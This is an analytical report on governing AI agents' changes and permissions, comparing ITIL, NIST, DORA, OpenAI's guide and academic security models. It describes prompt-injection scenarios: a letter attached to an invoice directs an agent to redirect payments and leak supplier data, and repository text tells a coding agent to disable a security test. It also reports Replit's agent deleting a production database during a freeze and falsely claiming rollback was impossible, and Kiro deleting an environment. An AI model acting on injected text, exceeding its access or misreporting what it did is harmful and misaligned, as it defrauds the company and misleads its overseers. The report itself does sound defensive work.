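Controls that block too much may lead employees to switch to tools that the company doesn't supervise. OpenAI therefore recommends telling operators which control stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. In OpenAI's own workspace agents, administrators decide which read and write actions are available and can limit the values an agent may enter, according to the company's *Workspace agents security overview*. Write actions need a person's approval by default, but whoever builds the agent can change the approval settings.

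### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, divides changes into three types:

- A standard change is routine and low-risk, and follows a documented procedure. Managers approve the procedure once, and staff can then repeat it without a new decision. Atlassian, which sells software for managing IT services, gives examples such as adding storage or replacing a failing router with an identical one.
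- A normal change needs assessment and approval each time. Under Metro State University's *Change Enablement* policy, which follows ITIL's fourth edition, the depth of the assessment depends on the risk. A colleague's review or an automated test may be enough, while a change advisory board, a committee that examines proposed changes, may advise on those with a high impact.
- An emergency change has to happen as soon as possible, usually to end or prevent an outage. Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management* policy lets engineers document such a change afterwards.

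A change's type determines how much review it gets. ServiceNow's *Change types* reserves the standard type for changes that staff make often, with repeatable steps and a proven history of success. ServiceNow's software skips approval by colleagues and the board for these changes.

Correcting the tax calculation in a payroll program, for example, would be a normal change. An engineer tests the correction on a copy of the system and files a change request, which a colleague reviews. This separation of author and approver, also called segregation of duties, prevents one person from controlling an entire change. The team can then release the correction in stages, first to one small office and then, if the payslips are right, to the rest of the company.

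If the payslips are wrong, the team rolls back to the previous version. Restoring the old program takes minutes, but it doesn't recover wages the company has already paid or retract payslips employees have already read. A staged release limits this harm by reducing how many people a bad version affects before someone notices.

A team can build the approval step into the tools its programmers already use. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), an annual report from a research group that is now part of Google Cloud, recommends that another team member approve every change during code review. The tools record who wrote the change and who approved it, and they can also enforce automated limits. For example, they could refuse a change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague had approved it.

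### NIST's configuration controls and OpenAI's guide

NIST turned these practices into formal requirements in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, from the US government programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces the controls on changes. Several correspond closely to OpenAI's recommendations for agents:

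| NIST control | What the organisation must do | Closest advice in OpenAI's guide |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2(3) | Keep earlier configurations for rollback | Define a recovery path for each consequential action |
| CM-3 | Review, approve or reject, and record controlled changes | Keep evidence of who authorised the work, what the agent did and what changed |
| CM-3(1) | Use automation to prohibit changes until designated people approve | Require an independent decision before a consequential effect |
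| CM-4 and CM-4(1) | Analyse the impact first, in a separate test environment | Assess the blast radius and test with malicious content |
| CM-5(4) | Require two people to authorise changes to chosen components | Require stronger approval for sensitive actions |
| CM-5(5) | Limit and review privileges to change production systems | Give the agent only the access and time that the task needs |
| CM-7(5) | Block all software except approved programs | Keep an inventory of approved tools and block unknown ones |

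Organisations choose how to apply many of these controls. Under CM-5(4), for example, they decide which components need two people's authorisation. FedRAMP does not include CM-5(4) in any of its baselines, the sets of controls it expects of cloud services.

The two frameworks also cover different actions. NIST's text, as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, applies change control to actions such as changing system settings or operating procedures, installing upgrades and repairing vulnerabilities. Updating a customer's address or paying a supplier changes only ordinary business data, so staff don't normally file a change request for it. Reading a confidential file changes no configuration. OpenAI's list of consequential actions is wider and includes moving sensitive data, spending money and taking other significant actions outside the company. For those,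 a company has to borrow the principles of change management, because its existing process probably won't apply.

### DORA's finding on external approval

DORA's 2019 report tested whether approval by someone outside the team makes changes safer. Its survey had almost 1,000 respondents, mostly engineers and managers, about half of them in North America. The researchers grouped them by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and what share of changes caused a failure. They compared these results with how each organisation approved changes.

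Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an external body, such as a change advisory board. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the highest-performing group.

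DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to combine many changes into one large release. More can go wrong in a large release, and the cause of a failure is harder to find. The survey data supported this explanation. DORA concluded that teams should move to peer review and automated tests, and that boards should focus on coordination and major business decisions.

The survey can't establish that external approval caused the poor results. It collected answers at one point in time, and DORA says that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some teams may have had strict approval because they were already performing badly. The respondents came from mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards people who already knew DORA's preferred methods. Because the performance groups partly measure speed, an extra approval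 step would count against a team even if it prevented some failures.

The failure rate is therefore the more relevant result for safety. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes an earlier analysis of surveys from 2014 to 2017 that also found no correlation between external approval and failure rates. Finding no evidence of a benefit doesn't prove there is none, but it gives companies little reason to send every change to a board.

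Records of actual changes show a similar weakness. *Implementing technology change*, a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, examined over a million production changes made by a sample of financial firms in 2019. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some firms' boards rejected none all year. Still, 3.8% of major changes caused incidents, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Firms attributed the difference to the complexity of major changes. As with Claude Code's approval prompts, a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, since teams may have corrected weak proposals before submitting them.

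The same review found fewer problems at firms that made smaller, more frequent releases, which agrees with DORA. It also found fewer at firms with well-established governance, so it doesn't support abandoning controls. *The New Change Management* reports a comparable pattern in Forrester's own survey, where effective change management correlated strongly with better availability but sending every change to a board didn't correlate with it.

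DORA and the FCA collected this evidence before companies used agents for such work. Peer review may work less well for agents' changes, because a colleague who wrote a change can explain the choices behind it and answer for them later. The findings are still relevant to where a company puts its reviewers. Someone who knows the system and sees a small change early will probably find mistakes more easily than a committee that sees a large change late.

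### A coding agent that can propose but not merge

In rough outline, OpenAI's coding example has a developer ask an agent to fix a bug in a private repository's parser, a component that interprets structured input. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but it may not bypass security controls or put code into production.

Some text in the repository tells the agent to install an unapproved dependency, a package of outside code that the program would rely on, and to disable a security test. If the agent follows the text, several controls limit what happens:

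1. The dependency policy refuses the unapproved package, whatever reason the agent gives for installing it.
2. The repository's rules block the change that would disable the security test.
3. The agent's permission ends at the draft pull request, so it can't merge the change into the main version of the code.
4. Egress controls limit where the agent's programs can send data, and logs let the security team investigate the attempt.

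The most the agent can complete is a draft that someone may reject. OpenAI accepts that the agent could still waste time or propose a harmful change.

The egress controls are necessary even though the agent can't merge anything. Running a test executes code that the agent may have just edited. If the test could connect to any address, it could send the private source code to an outsider before a human reviewed the pull request.

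The company also has to decide who may approve the draft. If the developer who gave the agent the task also approves its work, one person controls the change from request to release, even though the agent wrote the code. A second developer should review the draft to preserve the separation of duties. That reviewer should see the code changes and test results as well as the agent's summary, because the summary could leave out the disabled test.

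A draft pull request works well because software developers already have a place to put changes that haven't taken effect. Many other systems have no such place. A customer database, for example, may apply a new address as soon as the agent submits it, so the company would have to add a queue of pending changes or a gate that holds the call.

### Changes to the agent itself

A company has to control changes to the agent as well as changes the agent proposes, because a new tool can alter what the agent can do even if its task stays the same. In OpenAI's example, a company approves a read-only connector, the software that links an agent to an outside service, and a later update adds a write action or a new destination.

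Suppose a company has approved a support agent that reads outside emails and searches internal tickets. The connector's supplier then adds an "update ticket" action. MCP servers publish their own lists of tools, so the action could appear in the agent's list without anyone at the company changing a setting. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the agent would now have all three restricted properties, since it could process untrustworthy emails, read private tickets and change them. If its credential already permitted writing, the ticket system would accept the new calls.

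OpenAI recommends treating such an update as a security change and blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. In practice, the company could do the following:

1. Record each approved tool, with its owner, its expected effect and the agents that may use it.
2. Compare the connector's current actions and arguments with that record after every update.
3. Keep the existing search available but refuse the new action.
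4. Review the new action alone and together with the agent's other tools. Access to private data becomes more dangerous, for instance, when the agent can also send messages outside the company.
5. Approve the action for particular agents, with any limits it needs, and keep a way to switch it off quickly.

A gate that refuses unlisted actions, as AgentCap's does, already performs the third step, whereas one that allows them by default would let the agent use the new action immediately. Checking only action names would miss some changes. The supplier might keep the name "search tickets" while making the search cover every department, or rewrite the tool's description in a way that affects which calls the model makes.

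Updates from suppliers are a known weakness in ordinary change management. The FCA found that most firms in its review did not track third-party changes effectively, and firms said suppliers often failed to tell them about changes. In 2019, changes caused 22% of the third-party incidents that regulated firms reported. Agents make this harder because the model can start using a new capability as soon as the harness offers it, whereas conventional software would usually ignore it until a programmer wrote code to call it.

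OpenAI also recommends a new review when an agent gains data access or autonomy, or moves to a different execution environment. A new model version deserves similar attention, since it may choose different actions with the same tools. These changes happen much less often than the agent's own actions, so a company can take more time to review them.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, whose software builds applications from users' descriptions, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Lemkin was partway through a 12-day experiment with the agent. According to The Stack, the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes.

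The agent then falsely reported that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. In a post that LatestLY reproduced, he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the central facts, writing that an agent "in development" had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The main missing control was therefore a separation between the development system, where the agent was working, and the production database. NIST's CM-5(5), which limits privileges to change production systems, covers this. The freeze was also not enforced, and an agent can disregard an instruction not to make changes. NIST's CM-3(8) calls on organisations to prevent or restrict changes in circumstances they define, which could include a freeze.

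Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback systems and worked on a planning mode that lets users discuss a project with the agent without risking their code. According to NDTV, Masad promised a refund and an investigation.

The separation addresses the deletion most directly, because an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it. A planning mode protects users only while they stay in it. Better rollback wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but it would have reduced the damage if Lemkin had known he could use it. A company should therefore get information about its backups from the backup system or its administrators, not from the agent that caused the problem.

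### The Kiro disruption at AWS

The facts of a December 2025 disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are less certain. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make certain changes. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the account came from four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report.

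Amazon disputed the newspaper's interpretation. It said the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

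An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers didn't need the usual approval from a second person.

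According to both accounts, the role allowed more than it should have. The claim that a second approval was missing comes from the newspaper's sources, but Amazon's response is consistent with it. The company added "mandatory peer review for production access", among other safeguards. This could mean that a colleague reviews each production change, or only that a colleague reviews who may have access. The second would be much weaker, since an engineer with properly approved access could still let an agent delete the wrong environment.

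Amazon is partly right that this was an access problem, since a narrower role would have prevented the disruption whether a person or an agent had proposed the change. But if the Financial Times' account is right, the engineer's broad permissions only made the deletion possible, and the agent chose that drastic repair. The incident shows why an agent shouldn't automatically inherit all of an engineer's permissions, though it doesn't show that agents are more dangerous than engineers, because a person might have made the same choice.

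Neither account mentions an attacker or hostile text, so tracking the source of data would have done little to prevent either incident. Ordinary limits on production access could have prevented both. Two publicised cases can't show how often agents damage production systems.

### Speed and volume

Even without agents, large organisations make too many changes for senior people to examine each one. The firms in the FCA's sample averaged 35,000 production changes in 2019, or about 96 a day. DORA considers it impossible in practice for a board to approve each change when teams release software continuously.

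Agents could make peer review impractical as well. Suppose a company has 50 agents that each propose 40 changes a day. If each review takes a colleague five minutes, they would take about 167 hours a day in total, the full-time work of roughly 21 people. The reviewers would face the same approval fatigue as users of Claude Code.

A lower failure rate may not compensate for higher volume. At the FCA's average rate of 1.6%, 35,000 changes a year would cause 560 incidents. If agents made ten times as many changes and failed half as often, there would be 2,800. Staged release helps only if the agent waits long enough for people or monitoring software to notice a problem. If it makes ten more changes in the meantime, the rollback can be harder because the later changes may depend on the faulty one.

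Stopping the agent also takes more than ending its current task. OpenAI points out that ending the task may leave an access token valid in another service, and that revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way. The company using the agent has to do both, and then repair whatever the agent changed.

### Which changes a company can pre-approve

ITIL's standard changes offer a way to reduce the number of reviews. A company can approve a type of change in advance if it has a firm limit and a reliable way to reverse it. Applied to agents, the division might look like this:

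| Proposed change | Limit | Reversal | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code on a separate branch | One repository, no automatic release | Discard the branch | Pre-approve |
| Create a test database | Fixed size, invented data, expires in a week | Delete the database | Pre-approve |
| Release a code change | Small change, staged release | Restore the previous version | Colleague reviews |
| Delete old customer records | A fixed list of records | Restore a tested backup | Data owner approves |
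| Email customers about a price rise | A fixed list of recipients | None | Authorised manager approves |

The limit has to cover the total as well as each change. Creating one database may be routine, but an agent that creates 500 could exhaust the budget. The company also has to test that it can reverse a change before relying on being able to do so, and keep the backup where the agent can't delete it. If an agent enters the wrong address for a customer, someone can correct the record, but a stranger may already have read a bank statement mailed to that address.

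ServiceNow's requirement of a proven history is also hard to apply to agents. Engineers may have replaced the same kind of router successfully hundreds of times, but their record is little evidence of how an agent that chooses its own steps will perform. A company using the agent can solve this by putting the approved steps in a fixed script and allowing the agent only to start it, with a restricted set of targets. The requirement then applies to the script's history. The agent can still run the script at the wrong time or on the wrong permitted target, so the script should check the system's condition first.

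Software outside the agent should also decide each change's type. If the agent could label its own proposal an emergency, it might avoid the normal review because the task seemed urgent. DORA recommends making the regular process fast enough for emergencies too, which would leave less reason for exceptions. For an outage that can't wait, the company could pre-approve a few narrow actions, such as restoring the last working version, and have an engineer decide on anything else.

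Low-risk changes that don't qualify as standard can go through automated tests, with a person reviewing only those that fail or exceed a limit. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns against treating all changes equally, because reviewers then have less time for the ones that need close attention. If a pre-approved change causes an incident, the company should return that type of change to individual review until it has corrected the cause.

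## One task under each framework, and under ordinary access control

A company might pre-approve payment of routine invoices but want a person to check any change to a supplier's bank account. One task can involve both. Suppose an employee asks an accounts-payable agent to pay a $4,200 invoice from Harlow Supplies, a regular supplier. An attacker has attached a letter to the invoice, instructing the agent to replace Harlow's bank account in the company's records and email the full supplier list to an outside address.

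If the agent follows the letter and then pays, the attacker gets the supplier list, the $4,200, and later payments to Harlow until someone notices.

### What the agent's role permits

Suppose the company relies on role-based access alone and gives the agent the same role as its accounts-payable clerks. The role has five permissions:

- read invoices and their attachments
- read supplier records
- update supplier records
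- pay up to $5,000 to a supplier on record
- send email

Clerks need all five permissions, for example to correct addresses and to email suppliers to confirm payments. But the same permissions let the agent carry out both of the attacker's instructions. The payment passes too, because the payee is still Harlow and the amount is within the limit. Checking the employee's rights as well as the agent's wouldn't help, since the employee has the same role.

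The log may also attribute the bank account change to the employee instead of the agent. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, reports that people across industries let agents use their credentials to sign in.

A narrower role can stop the agent from changing the supplier's bank details. Companies often separate the staff who pay suppliers from those who edit bank details, and the agent could likewise have permission only to pay. The letter might still take effect if a separate agent maintains the supplier records and accepts requests from the payments agent, which could pass on the attacker's instruction. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent with few privileges can induce a more privileged one to act. The paper is the AI company Perplexity's response to NIST's January request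 for information.

The email is harder to prevent through the role. The agent has to look up suppliers and write to people outside the company, and permission to send email usually doesn't specify which information may go to whom.

### The same task under the six frameworks

Under Meta's Rule of Two, this agent may not work unattended, because it reads outsiders' letters, has access to supplier records, and can pay, edit and send. The company could remove its ability to act and have it prepare a payment for an employee to release. The agent could then take neither harmful action, but it would no longer finish the job. If the company instead kept the tools and had a person approve each call, stopping the harmful actions would depend on that person.

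Data-flow tracking can stop both actions without taking away the agent's tools. CaMeL's plan for "pay this invoice" should contain no step for changing bank details or emailing a list, and the letter can't add one. FIDES and FORGE can block the bank change because it depends on an untrusted letter, and the email because it would send private data to an outsider. The legitimate payment is harder to handle, since its amount also comes from an outsider's document. The company would need an exception, such as accepting an amount that matches the purchase order. Harlow might also send a genuine notice of a new account in the same kind of letter, so someone would have to handle those notices separately.

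A policy gate could refuse any agent's change to the bank-account field, release one supplier's record at a time, and allow email only to the contact address on that record. The company would have to protect the contact address as well. Otherwise, an attacker could get the agent to replace Harlow's contact address and then email the new one. The gate would allow the email because the address would match the altered record.

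With approval prompts like Claude Code's, the employee would see two requests that have little to do with paying an invoice, but might approve them by reflex after dozens of ordinary ones. In a version of auto mode adapted to accounting, the reviewing model would receive the employee's request and the proposed calls, but not the letter. It would probably block the email as a disclosure of private data. It is less certain to block the bank change, because updating a supplier's record can look like part of paying the supplier.

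Delegated authority protects the payment if the employee approves its exact terms: Harlow, $4,200 and the existing account number. A payment to another account wouldn't match those terms, even if the agent had already changed the record. If the terms named only the supplier, the attacker would get the money. Approving the payment doesn't stop the email, so the mail service would have to require its own approval.

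Under OpenAI's enterprise guide, the company would require an independent decision before a new bank account took effect. A second employee could call Harlow on a number the company already had. The mail service would hold messages to unfamiliar outside addresses, and egress controls would limit other ways of sending data out, such as putting the list in a web request.

The results in the table follow from how each control works, assuming the company has configured it correctly. No known published test covers a task like this under all seven controls.

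| Control | What it judges | When | Who or what decides | Evidence | Stops the bank change? | Stops the email? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based access | Whether the role includes the operation | At each call | The supplier database and mail service | The agent's identity and role | Only if the role excludes bank details | No | Low, as most companies already have it |
| Rule of Two | The agent's combined abilities | Before the session | The developer | Its tools and inputs | Yes, if it can only prepare changes | Yes, if it can't send | An employee completes each payment |
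| Data-flow tracking | Where instructions and values came from | Before each call | An interpreter or monitor | Labels and earlier events | Yes, if the labels and policy are right | Yes, on the same condition | Fewer completed tasks, and exceptions to maintain |
| Policy gate | The call's fields and values | Before each call | Software with fixed rules | The call and trusted records | Yes, if a rule covers the field | Yes, if a rule covers the data and recipient | Writing and updating rules |
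| Approval in the harness | Whether the action fits the request | When the agent proposes it | The employee or a second model | The call, and for the model also the request | Uncertain | Probably with the model, uncertain with the employee | Interruptions, false alarms and misses |
| Delegated authority | Whether the action matches the approved terms | When the service receives it | The receiving service | A token or signed approval | Yes, if record changes need their own approval | Only if the mail service also requires approval | More requests, and changes to each service |
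| OpenAI's guide | The action's consequences | Before it takes effect | A second employee, the mail service and the network | A call to the supplier, and the destination | Yes, if the employee checks | Yes, if the mail service holds it | Staff time and delay |

Data-flow tracking and gates that check the source of an argument, such as AgentCap and ToolFence, directly use the fact that the instructions came from an outsider's letter. A fixed rule on the bank-account field or an independent decision would also stop the change if there were no attacker and the agent had proposed it by mistake.

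### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Most of these controls apply ideas much older than language models. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing systems that protect information. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), they expanded a list of five that Saltzer had drawn from his work on Multics, an early multi-user computer system.

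| Principle | Requirement | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection small and simple | Prefer a short rule on the bank-account field to a model's judgement |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse anything that no rule permits | Keep a new "export suppliers" tool off until someone approves it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access | Cover the browser and the shell as well as the email tool |
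| Open design | Don't depend on a secret design | Make sure the checks work against an attacker who knows them |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys | Have a second party confirm a new bank account |
| Least privilege | Grant only what the job needs | Let the agent read one supplier's record, not the whole list |
| Least common mechanism | Share as little as possible between users | Keep Harlow's letter out of memory that the agent uses for other suppliers |
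| Psychological acceptability | Make the protection easy to use correctly | Show the old and new account numbers in the approval request |

Economy of mechanism, fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and open design carry over unchanged because they concern the software that checks a request, whether a clerk or an agent makes it. Complete mediation may be the hardest to achieve. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". A company with an unchecked route out of its network has so far relied partly on its staff not to misuse it, but an agent might use that route because it followed instructions in a letter.

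Least privilege still limits the damage, but it protects less than it does with a clerk. A company that lets a clerk edit supplier records assumes that the clerk will mostly do so for the job. The agent can use the same permission differently after each document it reads. To judge whether a permission is safe, the company therefore has to consider both what the job requires and who can write to the agent's inputs.

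### Clark and Wilson's transactions

David Clark and David Wilson took their model from accounting. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), they argued that businesses usually worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy. They described two established ways to prevent fraud and error.

A well-formed transaction changes data only through a program that keeps the data consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a program that records a payment to a supplier also records the matching reduction in cash. Staff can't edit the ledger directly. The system stores each permission as a combination of three things:

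(user, program, data)

A clerk might have permission to use the payment program on the supplier ledger, but not to use any other program on it.

Separation of duty divides a process among several people. Clark and Wilson used the example of a purchase, in which different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A false invoice then fails unless someone has also recorded a matching order and delivery.

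Both ideas suit the Harlow task. The company could write a program that accepts a proposed bank account, stores it as pending, and activates it only after a second employee confirms it with the supplier. The agent could run this program but not edit the field directly. Even if the agent followed the attacker's letter exactly, it would create only a pending request.

The model also has a rule for information from outside the system, such as an invoice. Someone must certify that the program receiving it will either produce valid data or reject the input, for every possible input. A form that accepts only existing purchase order numbers can meet this requirement, but an agent that reads letters can't, because nobody can establish how a language model will respond to every possible letter. The company should therefore treat the agent as a user who runs certified programs and never as one of those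 programs.

Even then, a second identity doesn't always provide separation of duty. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that employees can defeat it by colluding. Two agents can fail together without colluding if one proposes the bank change and the other approves it after reading the same letter. The attacker would have influenced both, even though the log would show two identities. A different model might resist the letter better, but a reviewer who relies on separate evidence, such as the phone call to Harlow, provides much stronger protection.

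Clark and Wilson's model protects data from improper changes, not from disclosure, so it would not stop the email. To stop the email, the company needs a limit on where information can go, as in Bell and LaPadula's model.

### The controls in NIST SP 800-53

NIST's catalogue contains a control for each of these needs:

- AC-4, information flow enforcement, requires a system to enforce approved rules on where information may travel, both internally and to connected systems. A rule that keeps the supplier list inside the company would stop the email.
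- AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify duties that different individuals should perform and to set access rights accordingly. It supports separating payments from changes to bank details.
- AC-6, least privilege, limits users, and processes acting for them, to the access they need for their assigned tasks. It supports releasing one supplier's record instead of the list.

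AC-4 needs the least adaptation because it concerns the information and its destination. A rule on the supplier list works the same way whether a clerk decides to send the list or a letter causes an agent to try. AC-5 refers to individuals, so a company has to decide when two agents count as two individuals. AC-6 already covers software acting for a person, but it bases access on the task the company assigned. The attacker's letter changes how the agent uses its access without changing that assignment.

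NIST is adding to the catalogue through overlays, sets of guidelines that adapt the controls to particular kinds of AI system. Its proposed use cases include single agents and multi-agent systems. In January NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. The outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, a standard set of controls that includes AC-4, AC-5 and AC-6. If the agent overlays make the same assumption, they will supplement existing practice.

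### Whether existing practice is enough

In May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that issued the January request, published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that security concerns are a barrier to adoption, and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but "will require adaptation". The individual submissions differ on what has to change.

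*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviewed more than 80 submissions and found that the most common position, held by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend what already exists. The Harlow task supports this position, because rules on bank changes and on the supplier list would stop both actions with methods that companies already understand. But a company could also follow its usual process, give the agent a clerk's role and never consider that an attachment might direct it. New guidance would have to make that risk explicit.

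Wallsten and Oh Lam also warn that even a voluntary NIST standard can become the benchmark in negligence cases, government purchasing and insurance, so choosing one design for agent identity over others could disadvantage firms that built a different one.

In Perplexity's response, Li and colleagues explain why older mechanisms fit agents badly. They write that desktop systems give users broad rights on the assumption that most act in good faith, that audits and penalties deter many of the others, and that people act fairly slowly. An agent can misuse its rights much faster than a person could, and an audit of company staff won't deter an outsider who wrote a letter. Li and colleagues would keep Saltzer and Schroeder's principles and add at least one layer of conventional code whose decisions don't depend on a language model. For permissions, they suggest starting with roles and adding limits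 on total risk.

For example, a company could score a payment at 3 points and a bank account change at 6, and limit each task to 8. The agent could do either alone but would need approval to do both. However, someone has to choose those numbers, and an attacker could have the agent change the account in one task and wait for the next invoice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that detailed permissions are hard to write, check and maintain, and that nobody has worked out how to specify every legitimate sequence of steps for an open-ended agent. These difficulties matter less for an accounts-payable agent, which has a narrow job, than for a general assistant.

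The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by AI developers, goes further and calls traditional security approaches "insufficient". It accepts that conventional controls can govern an agent's tools and environment, but argues that the model and the harness create risks that those controls were not designed to handle. It wants to combine fixed controls with defences that reason about the situation. Such a defence might detect that a supplier has no reason to ask for a list of other suppliers, even if no rule covers the request.

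The difficulty is that an attacker can also write text to mislead the reasoning defence. A company can limit this risk by allowing an action *a* only if both checks pass:

allow(*a*) = rules(*a*) ∧ review(*a*)

Because the symbol ∧ means "and", the reviewing model can stop an action that the rules permit but cannot permit one that they forbid. The Forum also lists unsafe configuration among its four main concerns and calls it a foundational lesson from traditional cybersecurity. Giving an agent a clerk's full role is arguably an example, so part of the problem comes from applying existing practice badly.

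Anthropic (2026) emphasises harm by an agent that nobody has attacked or misused. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. If there were 900 emails from the last month and 200 from that person, with 15 in both groups, the agent would delete 1,085 emails instead of 15. In another example, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

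Anthropic argues that NIST's definition of a security incident doesn't fit such cases. The definition refers to events that occur "without lawful authority", but the user gave the agent access to the calendar. NIST's incident-response guide gives seven examples of incidents, and each begins with "an attacker".

This is a gap in how organisations classify and report harm, and existing controls can still prevent much of that harm. Anthropic recommends narrower tools and notes that an agent that makes payments may not need to pay arbitrary recipients. But Anthropic's calendar example shows that the company would have to limit every channel that can carry the supplier list, not only email.

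US agencies have since addressed part of Anthropic's complaint. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that on 16 October NIST and two security agencies defined a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromises the operator's policies or limits. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among these incidents, so the definition might cover the subscription renewal in OpenAI's invoice example. It would not cover the Harlow letter, because the agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to revise its incident-response guide and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

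Anthropic opposes mandatory designs because agents are changing quickly and early rules could lock in a poor approach. It sells agents, so it also has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules. A regulator could reduce the risk of lock-in by requiring a result, such as independent confirmation of new bank details, and leaving the design to each company.

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) also focuses on harm without an attacker, in this case from unreliable agents. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same agent often produced different results on the same task under identical conditions. Between models released in early 2024 and those from late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only marginally. The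 five researchers argue that SP 800-53 and NIST's AI risk framework address adversaries but do not fully cover this risk. They recommend testing each task several times and borrowing from fields such as aviation, where a system must demonstrate reliability before it enters service.

The researchers also distinguish agents that assist a person from agents whose output takes effect directly. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. If it processed 10,000 invoices a month for a company, it would get 1,000 wrong. The researchers think autonomous work in critical domains will probably require a success rate of at least 99.9%. At 99.9%, the agent would get 10 invoices wrong each month.

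But accounting controls have never depended on clerks being that reliable. If matching invoices to orders and deliveries caught 99% of the 1,000 errors, 10 would remain, the same number as with the more reliable agent and no checks. Staff would still have to deal with the 990 rejected payments, so a more reliable agent would reduce their work even where the checks succeed. Consistency alone also doesn't protect against prompt injection, since a perfectly consistent agent could change Harlow's bank account every time it read a letter with instructions to do so.
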